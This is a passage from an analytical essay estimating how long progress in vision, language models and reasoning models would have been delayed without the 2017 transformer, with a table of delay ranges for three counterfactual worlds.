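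Alexander's description fits 2026 better than 2018. Researchers had plenty of proposals in 2018, including Facebook's convolutional translator, memory networks and a recurrent network that could run in parallel. But OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs, and no company yet had billions of dollars depending on the next language model. Slow progress with LSTMs would have disappointed a few research teams, which is much less pressure than Alexander has in mind. Once someone found a good design, developers would still have had to do most of the scaling up.

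Christiano's general view of progress still suggests a short wait. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he explained sudden jumps such as AlphaGo by saying that too few people had been working on the problem to fill in the earlier steps. In 2017, by contrast, Google and Facebook were competing directly on translation and published rival designs a month apart.

### Vision and game playing

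The image recognition boom of 2012 would not have been delayed, because the transformer came five years later. Subsequent progress in vision might have been slightly slower. The first vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks for the same performance, a gap that compute growth of 4.1-fold a year would close in six months to a year. Better convolutional networks later removed most of that advantage, so the delay would probably have been only months. Systems that answer questions about pictures would have had to wait longer, because they also depend on language models.

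Without transformers, DeepMind would also have built its Go and chess systems at the same time, because AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero relied on convolutional networks and tree search.

### Language models

For language models, the answer depends mostly on the choice of world:

| World | What ends the delay | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paper | Another team, or the same one, builds a transformer | A few months to 2 years |
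| Add-on | Better recurrent networks with some attention | 6 months to 3 years |
| No attention | Compute growth, or a good parallel recurrent network | 4 to 7 years, and more than 10 if budgets stall |

The range for the missing-paper world is a judgement, not a calculation, based on how close several groups had come to the transformer. For the add-on world, the lower figure assumes the twofold gap seen in translation, and the upper figure assumes a gap as wide as the plain LSTM's at 2017 compute. The range for the no-attention world comes from the fitted curves. High-quality parallel recurrent networks appeared about six to eight years after 2017, even though researchers had little reason to look for them. Without transformers, researchers would have looked harder, but they would also have had fewer existing components to borrow.

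People who ask what would have happened "if the transformer had not been invented" usually imagine a world where only the paper is missing, or something close to it. In that world, a delay of one to two years seems most likely. The people who wrote the paper would still have been at Google, working on the same problem, and their rivals would have been close behind. A five-year delay would require all these groups to miss a design that most of them were already approaching, and none of the evidence suggests it was that hard to find.

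The invention matters most in the world without attention, and the fitted curves describe that world fairly well. But attention dates from 2014, so the delay in that world measures the value of attention in general rather than the value of the 2017 paper.

In all three scenarios, the delay would have been shortest for weak language models and longer for more capable ones. Replacing the transformer in GPT-1 with an LSTM lowered its score by 5.6 points, but the LSTM still benefited a great deal from pre-training, so the text classifiers of 2018 would have arrived at about the same time.

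### Reasoning models

Reasoning models would have been delayed too, because they start from language models. Training them requires a language model that can already solve some of the training problems, and Forethought cites several works in which small models trained this way levelled off far below larger ones. It considers this evidence only suggestive, because nobody has measured how the benefit of this training grows with compute.

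Reasoning models might have been delayed slightly less than language models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first public reasoning model followed about eighteen months later, in September 2024. If researchers spent part of that time developing the training method, they could have done some of that work on weaker models while waiting for a base model as strong as GPT-4. A one-year delay in language models might then have delayed reasoning models by only several months.

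In the worlds with little or no attention, the delay could also have been longer. A reasoning model writes thousands of words of working and has to find exact numbers and intermediate results in them, which is the task recurrent networks with a fixed memory do worst. But because their memory doesn't grow as they write, they need less computation than a transformer to produce long answers. Developers might have had such models write out longer reasoning and repeat important results along the way. Nobody has trained a large recurrent model without any attention the way OpenAI trained o1 and published a comparison with a transformer, so it's unclear which effect would have been larger.
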